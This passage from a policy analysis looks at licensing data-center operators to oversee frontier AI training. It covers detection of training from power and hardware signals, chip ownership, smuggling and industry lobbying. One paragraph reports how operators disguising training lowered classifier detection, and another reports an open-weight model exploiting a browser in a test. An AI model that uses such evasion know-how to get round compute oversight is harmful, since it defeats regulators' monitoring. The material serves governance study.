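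A related method needs no examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current drawn by an H200 doing only the work its operator had declared, then looked for anything that did not match. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the training it was tested on and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That rate is good for one chip, but an inspector monitoring 40,000 chips separately at the same rate would get about 4,500 false alarms an hour, and so would have to combine the readings in some way. Some flaws in the first recording can also make the method miss training without warning.

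Monitoring a whole building with one meter would be much cheaper. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

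However, these data were simulated, because measurements from real sites are proprietary. Other work, including some kinds of large-scale inference, can have a rhythm similar to the one the method detects. Operators may also install equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid, which could weaken or remove the rhythm. The method would also flag training runs that are too small to matter, because the rhythm does not show how many operations a run has used.

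All four studies also tested whether an operator could disguise training. Detection mostly remained high, but Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognized only 43% of the training in its hardest case. Disguise often made training slower or less efficient, which would discourage some developers but might not discourage one with a strong financial or political motive. Operators may also find better ways to hide training than the ones researchers have tried.

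### Why most flags could be wrong

A classifier that is 95% accurate can still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, and ten of them are carrying out frontier training runs. The classifier misses 5% of those ten and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On average, the provider would get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
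| Frontier training | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Other work | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 flags would be correct, or about one in six. Ordinary customers are so numerous that a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the frontier runs do. With the error rates Rahman and Tajdari measured, about one flag in four would be correct.

Compute accounting can reduce this problem considerably. If the provider first excludes customers with too few chips to reach the threshold, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 remain, including the ten frontier developers. The same classifier would then produce 9.5 correct flags and two false ones, so about five in six flags would be correct. Heim and colleagues recommend this kind of filter and would also ask the remaining customers to declare what they are doing. The provider would use the classifier to check the declarations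 and look more closely at doubtful cases.

Frequent checks create more false alarms. If a provider ran the classifier every day and the errors were independent, it would flag 99% of the ordinary customers at least once in 90 days. Because a frontier run lasts for weeks, the provider could instead wait to act until it had flagged a customer for several days in a row.

Whether the remaining error rate is acceptable depends on what happens after a provider flags a workload. A provider that only asks the customer for an explanation can tolerate a fair number of mistakes. Heim and colleagues think even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider has to report the customer to a regulator.

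### Training that resembles ordinary use

The methods above work best for pre-training, because the chips repeat the same steps for weeks. After pre-training, many developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning. The model tries to solve problems, a program or another model scores its answers, and the developer updates the weights to make successful answers more likely. The model has to write new answers after each update, through much the same process it uses to answer a customer's questions.

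*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning with the same software they use to serve the public. In its test, generating answers took 49% of the run's time on ordinary problems and 58% on problems that needed longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a model trained on programming and 91% for one trained on mathematics. The share rose above 95% when the models could write longer answers. A provider that looked at a random moment of such a run would therefore usually see inference.

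According to *ReFlow* (2026), recent systems increasingly generate answers on one set of machines while another set updates the model. To a provider, the first set might look like a chatbot and the second like a fairly small training run, although both belong to one project. Developers split the work this way to save time, so a provider could misjudge a customer who isn't trying to hide anything.

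Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to count. While a model writes answers, memory speed limits the chip, so it performs fewer operations per second than in pre-training. A provider that assumed 34% utilization throughout might overestimate the total. A regulator would also have to decide whether the operations used to write answers count toward the threshold. If writing answers takes nine-tenths of the time, that decision could determine whether a run is covered.

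A model can often produce better results if it uses more compute during inference, when it answers a question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might therefore become as capable as one trained above it. The provider could count the training operations correctly and still overlook a dangerous model. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the training-compute rules it examined placed a duty on inference, though it still considers thresholds useful as a first screen.

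*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping the threshold of 10^26 operations and adding a lower one, such as 10^24, for models that developers have further trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. Under the assumptions used above, a customer could reach 10^24 operations in 90 days with about 380 H100s. Many more companies can rent a cluster of that size, so the provider would have many more customers to check. It would also need to know what kind of further training each one had done.

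The November 2026 US rule on data centers with Chinese customers mostly avoids these difficulties because its threshold is based on the capacity a customer can use, whether for training or inference. Only its exemption for recommender systems depends on what the customer computes.

### What stays hidden without access to code

According to Heim and colleagues, a provider that cannot inspect code and data cannot verify what data a customer trained on, which model the customer is running, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. Billing and hardware data do not reliably reveal these facts.

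Several of the rules above depend on facts of this kind. Biden's order had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, but a provider could not have recognized such a model from its use of chips. To apply SB 1047's lower threshold for fine-tuned models, a provider would have had to know which model its customer had started from. In both cases the provider would have depended on what the customer told it.

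*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers detecting training by monitoring a chip's memory for changes to a model's weights, which training updates repeatedly. It estimates that this method would take up to three years to develop. It also rejects the simpler idea of identifying training by its number format, because some developers already train large models in the low-precision formats common in inference.

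Confidential computing might let customers prove more about their work without revealing their code. Many modern chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to see into. The hardware can issue a signed statement about what ran there. A customer could use this statement to show that it ran a particular safety test and got a certain result, or that it did not use a certain dataset, while keeping the model and data secret.

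*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers chips that would count their own operations. Signed counts would be especially useful for captive providers, because a regulator could be more confident that the figures came from the chips and not from the company's own software.

Cloud companies already offer confidential computing to keep customers' data secret, but Heim and colleagues found in 2024 that nobody had fully tested it for proving facts about AI models in commercial use. Proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data required the developer to show sensitive data to the verifier. A provider could not get such proof from an unwilling customer, but a law could make it a condition of renting a very large cluster.

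## How much leverage control of computing power gives

Licensing gives a regulator little leverage if developers can easily get chips elsewhere, even if the licensed providers recognize every frontier training run. Supporters of licensing argue that developers can't, because whoever controls the large clusters controls frontier training. Figures for 2025 and 2026 largely support this claim for the biggest runs. They also show that about half of the computing power at the leading AI labs belongs to the lab's own company, so there is often no separate provider to act as gatekeeper.

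### Who owns the chips

Five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google has the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022. About three quarters of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, chips it designs itself, whereas the other four companies mostly rely on Nvidia.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese site Yam News (2026). Yam News also reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but relies heavily on slower ones. These figures are based on where the chips are located, and American cloud companies also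 own many of the chips in other countries.

The companies that own chips are not always the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power five leading labs were using in December 2025:

| Lab | Capacity in use, converted to H100s (90% range) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google |
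| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI lab, formerly xAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70 million) | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives as the world total. Much of the rest does other work, such as choosing which advertisements and posts people see.

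### How large the leading training runs are

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI still listed it as the record a year later. Developers often keep these figures secret, so there may have been larger runs since. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, but calls this estimate speculative. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model crossed the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order, but the companies that rented Anthropic the chips probably could.

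In the earlier examples, a start-up needed 40,000 H100s for 96 days to reach 10^26 operations. A run the size of Grok 4's would need 200,000 for the same period. Companies other than the five largest owners hold roughly 5 million H100s, in principle enough for about 120 clusters of 40,000 chips but only 25 clusters of 200,000. The real numbers are much lower because many of these owners have only a few thousand chips each. Controlling the large clusters is therefore a good way to control the very largest runs, but a less reliable way to control runs just above 10^26.

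Leading AI supercomputers may become even harder to build. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading system in 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power.

### What a regulator gains

A regulator could cover the main suppliers of all five labs by licensing only seven companies: Amazon, CoreWeave, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX.

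A regulator would also have physical sites to inspect. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centers were running or under construction in July 2026, with capacity equal to roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Inspectors could visit 60 sites in a year. They would miss most of the world's chips but would probably see the clusters that developers use for the largest training runs. They would need to update their list often, because the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier 2026). Sites that serve Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta have each held the record.

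Finally, a provider can cut off a customer during a training run. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the customer would not lose all its work, but it would need another cluster to finish. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes a tight supply of chips and memory, which would make 200,000 spare chips hard to find.

This power is most useful against runs that last for weeks or months. Lee expects that by the end of 2027, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin will be able to complete more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. A run of 10^26 operations is about five times as large as GPT-4's, so the whole site could finish one in less than a day. Developers will probably use such a site for much larger runs, but a regulator that wanted to stop a run near the threshold would have to know about it in advance.

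### When the gatekeeper is the developer

The in-house labs of Google, Meta and SpaceX accounted for about 52% of the computing power in the table. The true in-house share is somewhat lower because Meta also rents from Google and CoreWeave.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips from providers with a financial interest in their success. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Some providers also build sites largely for one customer. Oracle did this for OpenAI in Abilene, and cutting OpenAI off would leave that data center idle.

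Captive computing is likely to become more common. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own computing capacity, and that Anthropic planned to buy many TPUs in 2026. Klein wrote in November that "the labs are becoming hyperscalers," the industry's word for the largest cloud companies.

To counter the incentive for captive providers to collude on false reports, Heim and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, whistleblower schemes and rules on independence.

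A regulator could start by demanding delivery records from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, and asking Google to account for every chip. Epoch AI already estimates each owner's capacity largely from these suppliers' published revenue. But delivery records would not show how Google uses the chips. The table gives a wide range for Google DeepMind because outsiders don't know how Google divides its capacity among its AI lab, its cloud customers and its other products. A license could require Google to disclose this, and an auditor with no financial interest in the company could check the disclosure with its own instruments or with signed counts from the chips.

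Whistleblowers could help because a large training run involves many employees, and a company would find it hard to deceive all of them. Making a captive provider's compliance staff independent is more difficult. A law could require the provider to put them in a unit that does not answer to the head of the AI lab, but the same company would still pay them, and they would be unlikely to deny chips to its most important project without an order from the regulator.

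For Google, Meta and SpaceX, an operator license would therefore amount to direct supervision of an AI developer. This differs from the banking model, but it could still work. The government would get a right of entry, an inventory of chips and a permit it could revoke. The regulator would have to refuse unapproved runs itself, because there would be no independent company to do it.

### Providers in other countries

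About 18% of the compute in Epoch AI's estimate went to countries other than the United States and China. An American license could cover the part owned by American companies if it applied to their foreign subsidiaries, which the 2024 cloud rule left out. It would not cover foreign-owned providers operating abroad.

This gap may not shrink. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 China will own around 15% of the world's AI compute, Europe around 5% and other countries outside the United States around 11%. Some large projects planned in those other countries total almost 24 gigawatts, more than twice what the leading system of 2030 might need. However, *Compute Forecast* rates them as less certain to be built than projects in Europe or the United States.

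Like Egan and Heim's scheme, the one Heim and colleagues propose depends on adoption by several countries. They expect foreign governments to be concerned about privacy and about who oversees data centers that serve many countries. The scheme might also make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies.

Supporters can reply that foreign providers need chips from the same few suppliers. The United States and its allies could therefore sell large numbers of chips only to operators that accept the licensing conditions, as the AI Diffusion Rule tried to do. Protests from allies and chip companies contributed to the end of that rule, so this leverage exists but is politically difficult to use. Foreign providers make a national license less effective but not useless, and agreements with the few countries building very large sites would cover much of the computing power that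 the license misses.

### China's own chips

The United States has less influence over chips that China makes itself, but China still makes few of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Liang counts only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest.

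Besides renting American chips abroad, Chinese companies have obtained them illegally. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts the total smuggled through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute. That implies a national total of roughly 2 million H100s, only slightly more than OpenAI was using at the time.

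But 2 million H100s are ten times as many as a run the size of Grok 4's would need if it lasted 96 days. The Chinese government or a large Chinese company could probably assemble a cluster for such a run if it considered the run important enough. American licenses therefore could not control frontier training everywhere. Preventing every dangerous run, as Scher and colleagues want to do, would require an agreement with China. A domestic license would still cover most of the world's largest clusters, and the case for it is stronger if the main worry is American developers.

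### Training spread over several sites

A developer can also divide a training run among several data centers. Epoch AI expects that training runs will stop getting longer after about 2027, and that developers could respond by using more chips, in larger clusters or across more clusters.

Splitting a training run across sites would defeat rules that apply to each cluster separately. The reporting threshold for clusters in Biden's order is equivalent to at least 50,000 H100s. A developer that needed 200,000 could use five sites with 40,000 each, and none would reach the threshold.

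Splitting the run across sites would slow it down, because the sites would have to keep exchanging results over longer and usually slower connections. Providers could also see the exchange. Heim and colleagues point out that providers already meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, and that this can help show whether machines elsewhere took part in a run. If one company operated all five sites, it would know from its billing records that a single customer was renting 200,000 chips.

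A regulator could address most dispersed training by counting a customer's chips across all sites, as the November 2026 rule does for linked data centers. If the customer used several providers, they or the regulator would have to compare records. Dispersed training therefore calls for a different threshold, but it is not a strong objection to licensing. It would become one if developers learned to train leading models efficiently across hundreds of small sites with different owners.

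### Falling compute needs

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a model that takes 40,000 H100s and 96 days to train today will take about 1,500 H100s and the same 96 days three years from now, and far more companies will be able to train it.

In a recent example from Stanford HAI, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights, thanks to more careful selection and cleaning of its training data. The comparison shows that size can be a poor guide to capability, though a few benchmarks do not cover everything Grok 4 can do, and a model with fewer weights does not necessarily take proportionally less compute to train. Transformer similarly reports that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite being pre-trained on more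 data than any other model.

Some specialized models take little compute to train. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield. That is less than a thousandth of the usual threshold. A threshold low enough to cover a dangerous model trained with so little compute would also cover many harmless ones.

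At the same time, the largest runs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has increased about fivefold each year since 2020. A threshold can follow the largest runs upward or follow a fixed level of ability downward, and the two quickly move apart:

| Years from now | To cover only the largest runs | To cover the same level of ability |
|---|---|---|
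| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

Neither trend is certain to continue, and there is reason to doubt the first because no known run had exceeded Grok 4's by mid-2026. But if both continue, the two thresholds will differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years. A regulator that left the threshold at 10^26 would cover a growing number of ordinary models while missing small ones with abilities that had once seemed dangerous.

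Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the best defense of compute controls, which is that the companies with the largest clusters also benefit from better algorithms. As long as more compute still improves models, the most capable ones will probably come from a few developers, whom governments can supervise through their compute. New dangers would then tend to appear first in models that a license covers. This is a good argument for raising the licensing threshold as the largest training runs grow.

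Controlling computing power does not help with abilities that remain dangerous after they have stopped being new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test for about $1,000 each. It used published security fixes to build attacks on the flaws before the fixes had reached users. Open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by only about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If their developers are outside the licensing system, supervising the leading companies may give governments a few months' warning of such an ability. Software companies could use that time to find ways to deliver fixes faster, but licensing data centers would not itself speed up delivery.

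## What cloud companies, AI developers and chipmakers have said

Microsoft called for data center licenses in 2023, but the rest of the industry has mostly argued about related measures, such as licenses for AI models, identity checks on cloud customers and limits on chip exports. A company's position on one of these measures does not reliably predict its position on the others. OpenAI, for example, asked Congress to license the most capable models but did not ask it to license the data centers used to train them.

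### OpenAI's request for model licenses

At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023). In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he more cautiously asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing highly capable models. An agency can refuse a license, whereas a developer that only has to register may not need approval.

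Altman told the senators that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models to cover, but he would prefer a threshold based on what a model can do. Six days later, he and two other OpenAI leaders suggested an international authority to inspect the most advanced AI projects, and wrote that tracking compute and energy use could help make it workable. They did not assign the tracking to cloud companies.

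The written testimony proposes duties only for AI developers. It mentions cloud providers only as partners that help OpenAI protect its models, and takes no position on customer checks or a duty to refuse compute.

GeekWire (2023) reported that Altman wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A model license would have imposed costs on OpenAI but could also have discouraged new competitors. Neither effect shows whether Altman was sincere. An operator license would have applied mainly to Microsoft, which owned the machines OpenAI used.

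### Google, IBM and Meta

Google published a policy agenda three days after the hearing, with suggestions on opportunity, responsibility and security (Walker, 2023, *A policy agenda for responsible AI progress*). It favored regulation in proportion to risk and wanted governments to explore trade controls on particular kinds of AI software and on organizations whose support for AI research could threaten global security. These controls would be closer to export rules than to a license for everyone who runs a large data center.

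In June 2023 Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred to have existing regulators oversee AI, with guidance from a central technical agency, rather than a new department. That approach would suit Google, because many different regulators already oversee its products. It would also leave no obvious agency to license data centers, since no existing regulator supervises the whole cloud industry.

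IBM disagreed with OpenAI more directly. Its representative at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and not the technology itself. In September 2023 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed AI licensing altogether. Under IBM's approach, a bank that used AI to decide on mortgages would have duties because of that use, regardless of who had trained the model or where, and a compute provider would have little to do. IBM sells AI tools to businesses and publishes some of its models for anyone to use, so it had commercial reasons to oppose requiring a license to develop AI models.

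Meta also releases models openly, and in 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that the bill would discourage developers from doing so. Liability for later misuse is a particular problem for Meta because a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. The bill's customer checks would not have affected Meta, which does not rent out its chips, so its opposition is weak evidence of whether it would accept such checks for cloud companies.

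### The advisers' report on identity checks

The cloud industry's case against identity checks relies heavily on a report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of technology and telecommunications executives who advise the White House. NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concludes that checking foreign customers' identities, as Trump's 2021 order required, "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse of American servers. It also says the checks could cause friction with allies whose help the United States needs against hackers.

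The committee reasoned that the most dangerous hackers are the best at posing as Americans. They can use stolen accounts, American addresses and phone numbers, or software that hides their location. NSTAC found no fast and accurate way for a company to tell foreign customers from domestic ones, and warned that extra rules for foreigners would give hackers another reason to look American. It preferred measures that detect abuse by anyone.

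The evidence behind this conclusion was mostly expert opinion. NSTAC had seen no rigorous study of the alternatives and acknowledged that nobody had documented the scale of the abuse well. Some government officials who briefed the committee expected identity checks to improve threat monitoring, but another had no data on whether they would be useful. Some financial industry representatives thought even banks' own customer checks were of limited use. Several briefers said the identity checks would do more harm than good, but the committee did not adopt this as a finding.

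The companies that would have had to carry out the checks were well represented. According to the minutes of NSTAC's *Member Conference Call* (2023), Microsoft's Scott Charney chaired the committee, and executives from Amazon and the chipmaker Broadcom led the study. The members approved it unanimously on 26 September 2023. The White House had asked for recommendations that kept "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model," so the study leaned toward voluntary measures from the start. These facts are a reason to want independent evidence for the argument about fake identities, but they don't show that it is wrong.

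The argument is much weaker for frontier training. NSTAC studied hacking, and finished its work five weeks before Biden's order added AI training to the planned rule. A start-up that had to negotiate for 40,000 H100s could not get them with just a stolen credit card, though it could still hide behind a shell company.

### What companies asked for in 2024

Seven months later, many cloud companies and trade associations cited the NSTAC report in their comments on the Commerce Department's proposed rule for foreign cloud customers.

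Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, objected to the rule as Commerce proposed it. *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (Friedman, 2024) quotes the company's warning that the rule would be ineffective and could drive customers to foreign providers or to "less secure on-premises infrastructure," meaning their own servers. Amazon also thought compliance would divert resources from better defenses against hackers. Microsoft, which had proposed customer checks itself, asked for narrower ones.

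Google and Amazon belong to NetChoice, a trade association that called the checks "overly burdensome" and said they could help foreign competitors. The Record reported that NetChoice also criticized Microsoft in its comment. Because NetChoice represents many companies, its comment does not establish what Google would have accepted on its own.

Four of the industry filings show how much the requests differed:

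| Filing | Identity checks | Reports on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Internet Infrastructure Coalition | Withdraw the rule | Delay them, and let providers rely on what customers declare |
| Joint letter from 11 associations | Reconsider them and rely more on programs against abuse | Put them in a separate rule, perhaps only for countries of concern |
| CCIA | Make programs against abuse the main method | Objects that detailed reports would damage trust in American providers |
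| BSA | Improve the requirements | Define clearly which models and training runs count |

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mostly represents small and medium-sized firms such as web hosts and data centers, opposed the rule most strongly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include major cloud providers, published the joint letter. Its signatories have quite different members and range from the US Chamber of Commerce to Japanese and German industry groups. BSA, a software association whose members include IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, asked for changes to most parts of the rule but not for its withdrawal.

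BSA also wanted the Secretary of Commerce to weigh more factors before using the "special measures" that would make providers refuse customers, but it did not reject the power altogether.

In its own filing, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the rule's objectives important and offered its concerns "in a spirit of partnership." But it had also signed the joint letter, which predicted that the identity checks would do little to achieve those objectives.

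### Whether the objections apply to large training runs

Much of the industry's criticism was about how many ordinary customers the rule would affect. The rule covered services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined," and the Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared that this vague phrase could include blog hosts and online storage for family photos. Commerce had also named proxy services, which might include the virtual private networks (VPNs) that many people use to protect their internet traffic. The coalition argued that the government should not require everyone "in effect to get a license to use the Internet."

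This is a good objection to the 2024 rule but a poor one to licensing the operators of frontier clusters, because a compute threshold like the one Egan and Heim proposed would exempt the blogger and still cover the start-up with 40,000 chips.

A threshold would also reduce the problem of telling Americans from foreigners. CCIA (2024) argued that a provider could be sure a customer was American only by checking every customer's identity. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, providers would not have to sort customers by nationality, because they would check all the very large ones. That would need a different legal basis, though, and CCIA argued that Commerce was already exceeding the emergency law behind the 2024 rule by indirectly requiring checks on Americans.

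CCIA was also concerned about customers' privacy. It pointed out that European law limits how much personal data a company may collect, and that 16 American states had passed broad privacy laws. It also worried that other governments would copy the rule and use it to identify dissidents and journalists. If a company rented thousands of chips, much of the data would be about the business, but a list of its owners would still contain personal details.

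The associations proposed abuse-prevention programs as an alternative, in which providers monitor account behavior and act on signs of an attack. The draft rule offered an exemption to providers with such programs, but CCIA complained that Commerce could revoke it at any time, without notice or an appeal. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition thought the exemption's requirements were so vague and extensive that meeting them might take more work than doing the checks.

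Monitoring behavior is a sensible way to stop hackers, but it is less helpful with a developer that pays its bills, attacks nobody and trains a dangerous model. The provider could see heavy computation but no abuse, and would still need to know who the customer was. CCIA noted that the exemption did not cover the reports on AI training, so Commerce apparently also distinguished between the two problems.

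### What providers said they could report

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition claimed that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and so cannot know when a customer is training a model. It added that companies that rent out servers do not usually employ people who could judge whether a model meets the government's technical criteria.

Providers' billing records are enough to rule out most customers as frontier developers. But the records do not show whether a model would help a hacker, which was part of how the draft rule defined a reportable model. The coalition pointed out that almost any model could help with some part of an attack, even if only by generating phone numbers to call. Without a numerical threshold, a cautious provider would have had to report nearly every foreign customer working on AI.

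The coalition also argued that the public should be able to comment first on the technical conditions Commerce planned to publish later, because those conditions would decide who had to report. BSA similarly asked for clear definitions and thresholds. A regulator could grant both requests and keep a reporting duty largely intact.

The joint letter raised a different practical problem. The reports would have to describe how a customer trained its model and protected it from theft. Providers do not normally know this, so they would have to ask the customer. The coalition wanted the law to let providers rely on the answer, so that an honest provider would not be punished for a customer's lie. But a provider that could accept any answer would have little reason to compare it with the customer's use of chips. A better rule might protect the provider only if it had made that comparison.

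The joint letter and BSA also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when cloud companies may disclose customer records without a court order or similar legal process. The letter asked Commerce to explain how the reports would fit with this law, and BSA wanted changes to avoid violations. If the reports conflict with the Act, Commerce cannot fix that by regulation, because an agency cannot override a statute, but Congress could add an exception for large training runs. The objection is therefore a reason to legislate, and it applies to American customers as well as foreign ones.

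The associations that signed the joint letter saw "potential benefits" in a more targeted reporting duty and suggested limiting it to countries of concern. Providers would then have reported a Chinese developer but not the Norwegian start-up in the earlier examples, even if both were training the same model. This limit would have protected business with allies, as the associations wanted. It would have done much less for a regulator worried about accidents or misuse, since those could come from a model trained in any country.

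### Oracle and Nvidia against the AI Diffusion Rule

The industry's next big dispute with the government was over the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which capped chip exports. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle lobbied against it, according to Fortune (2025).

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. In December 2024 its executive vice president Ken Glueck called the plan the government's worst technology idea since the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip designed to give officials access to private calls. Glueck (2024, *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*) predicted that the United States would "cede most of the world's advanced AI implementations to China" and might lose its lead in cloud computing, and that foreign chip designers would benefit. In January 2025 he called the rule "wildly overbroad" (Glueck, 2025, *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*).

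Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, wrote that the technology industry and advocates of a hard line on China fully agreed on the aim of staying ahead of it. He argued that the rule would have the opposite effect, because countries that could not buy enough American technology would turn to Chinese suppliers.

Oracle had a clear commercial interest in the outcome because it builds and rents out data centers. As an American company, it could have applied for universal authorization, but could then have placed no more than 7% of its chips in any one country outside the partner group. For example, a provider with 200,000 H100s could have put only 14,000 in Brazil. To host a cluster of 40,000 there, it would have needed about 570,000 chips in total. The limits would have been hardest on providers smaller than the market leaders that wanted to grow abroad.

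Nvidia's objections reflect its business of selling chips. In its statement, Nvidia praised Washington for long refraining from dictating how firms design and sell mainstream computers. Its vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "regulatory morass" that officials had "drafted in secret," according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia had more than 80% of the market for the type of chip most used in AI and earned more abroad than in the United States, with 17% of its revenue from China. It therefore had more to lose from worldwide export limits than a cloud company that mostly served Americans.

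Oracle and Nvidia objected mainly to the Diffusion Rule's limits on how many chips could go where, rather than to checks on who runs a data center. Their campaign against the rule is therefore weak evidence that they would oppose a domestic operator license, though they might oppose one for other reasons.

Anthropic took the other side in April 2025, when the Trump administration was deciding what to do with the rule. It argued for keeping export limits of this kind and for lowering the number of chips that companies in many countries could buy without a license. Anthropic rents most of its computing power and sells no chips, so the limits would have cost it little and might have slowed its Chinese competitors. Its position is also consistent with its long-standing warnings about the dangers of advanced AI. Supporting export controls does not commit Anthropic to accepting a license for the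 American data centers where it trains its own models.

### A change of tone by 2025

OpenAI had become more skeptical of regulation by August 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set the rules for risks to national security. When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, senators asked him how government approval of models would affect the race with other countries. He answered that requiring approval in advance would be "disastrous," according to Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025).

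This nearly reverses his 2023 proposal, since an agency that licenses the release of a model has to approve it first. By then a different party controlled the Senate, and the hearing was about winning the AI race, while the 2023 hearing had been about rules for AI. But Altman's answer concerned the approval of models. A cloud company's report on a large training run would not require anyone's approval, so he could consistently support one.

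Microsoft's Brad Smith, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave testified alongside him. CoreWeave is a specialist AI cloud, a smaller provider that mainly rents out AI chips. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that all four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach. This suggests CoreWeave would oppose a new operator license, but we cannot tell from a general plea for light regulation whether the company would accept customer checks above a high threshold. CoreWeave would be among the first companies to need a license and, unlike Google or Amazon, has no other large business to help pay for compliance.

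A year later, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 until the government gave permission, accepting something close to the advance approval Altman had warned against.

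## What gatekeeper duties cost providers and their customers

Cloud companies told the Commerce Department in 2024 that checking customers would cost far more than the department expected. They were probably right about a rule that covered nearly every foreign account. If a scheme covered only frontier training, the checks would cost very little compared with what those customers spend. Delays, liability and any duty to look at what a customer is computing would cost more than the checks.

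### Commerce's estimate for the 2024 cloud rule

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) estimated that its proposed rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For the low estimate, it counted 25 core cloud providers and assumed that 20 of them would have to set up customer checks. For the high estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, although it thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

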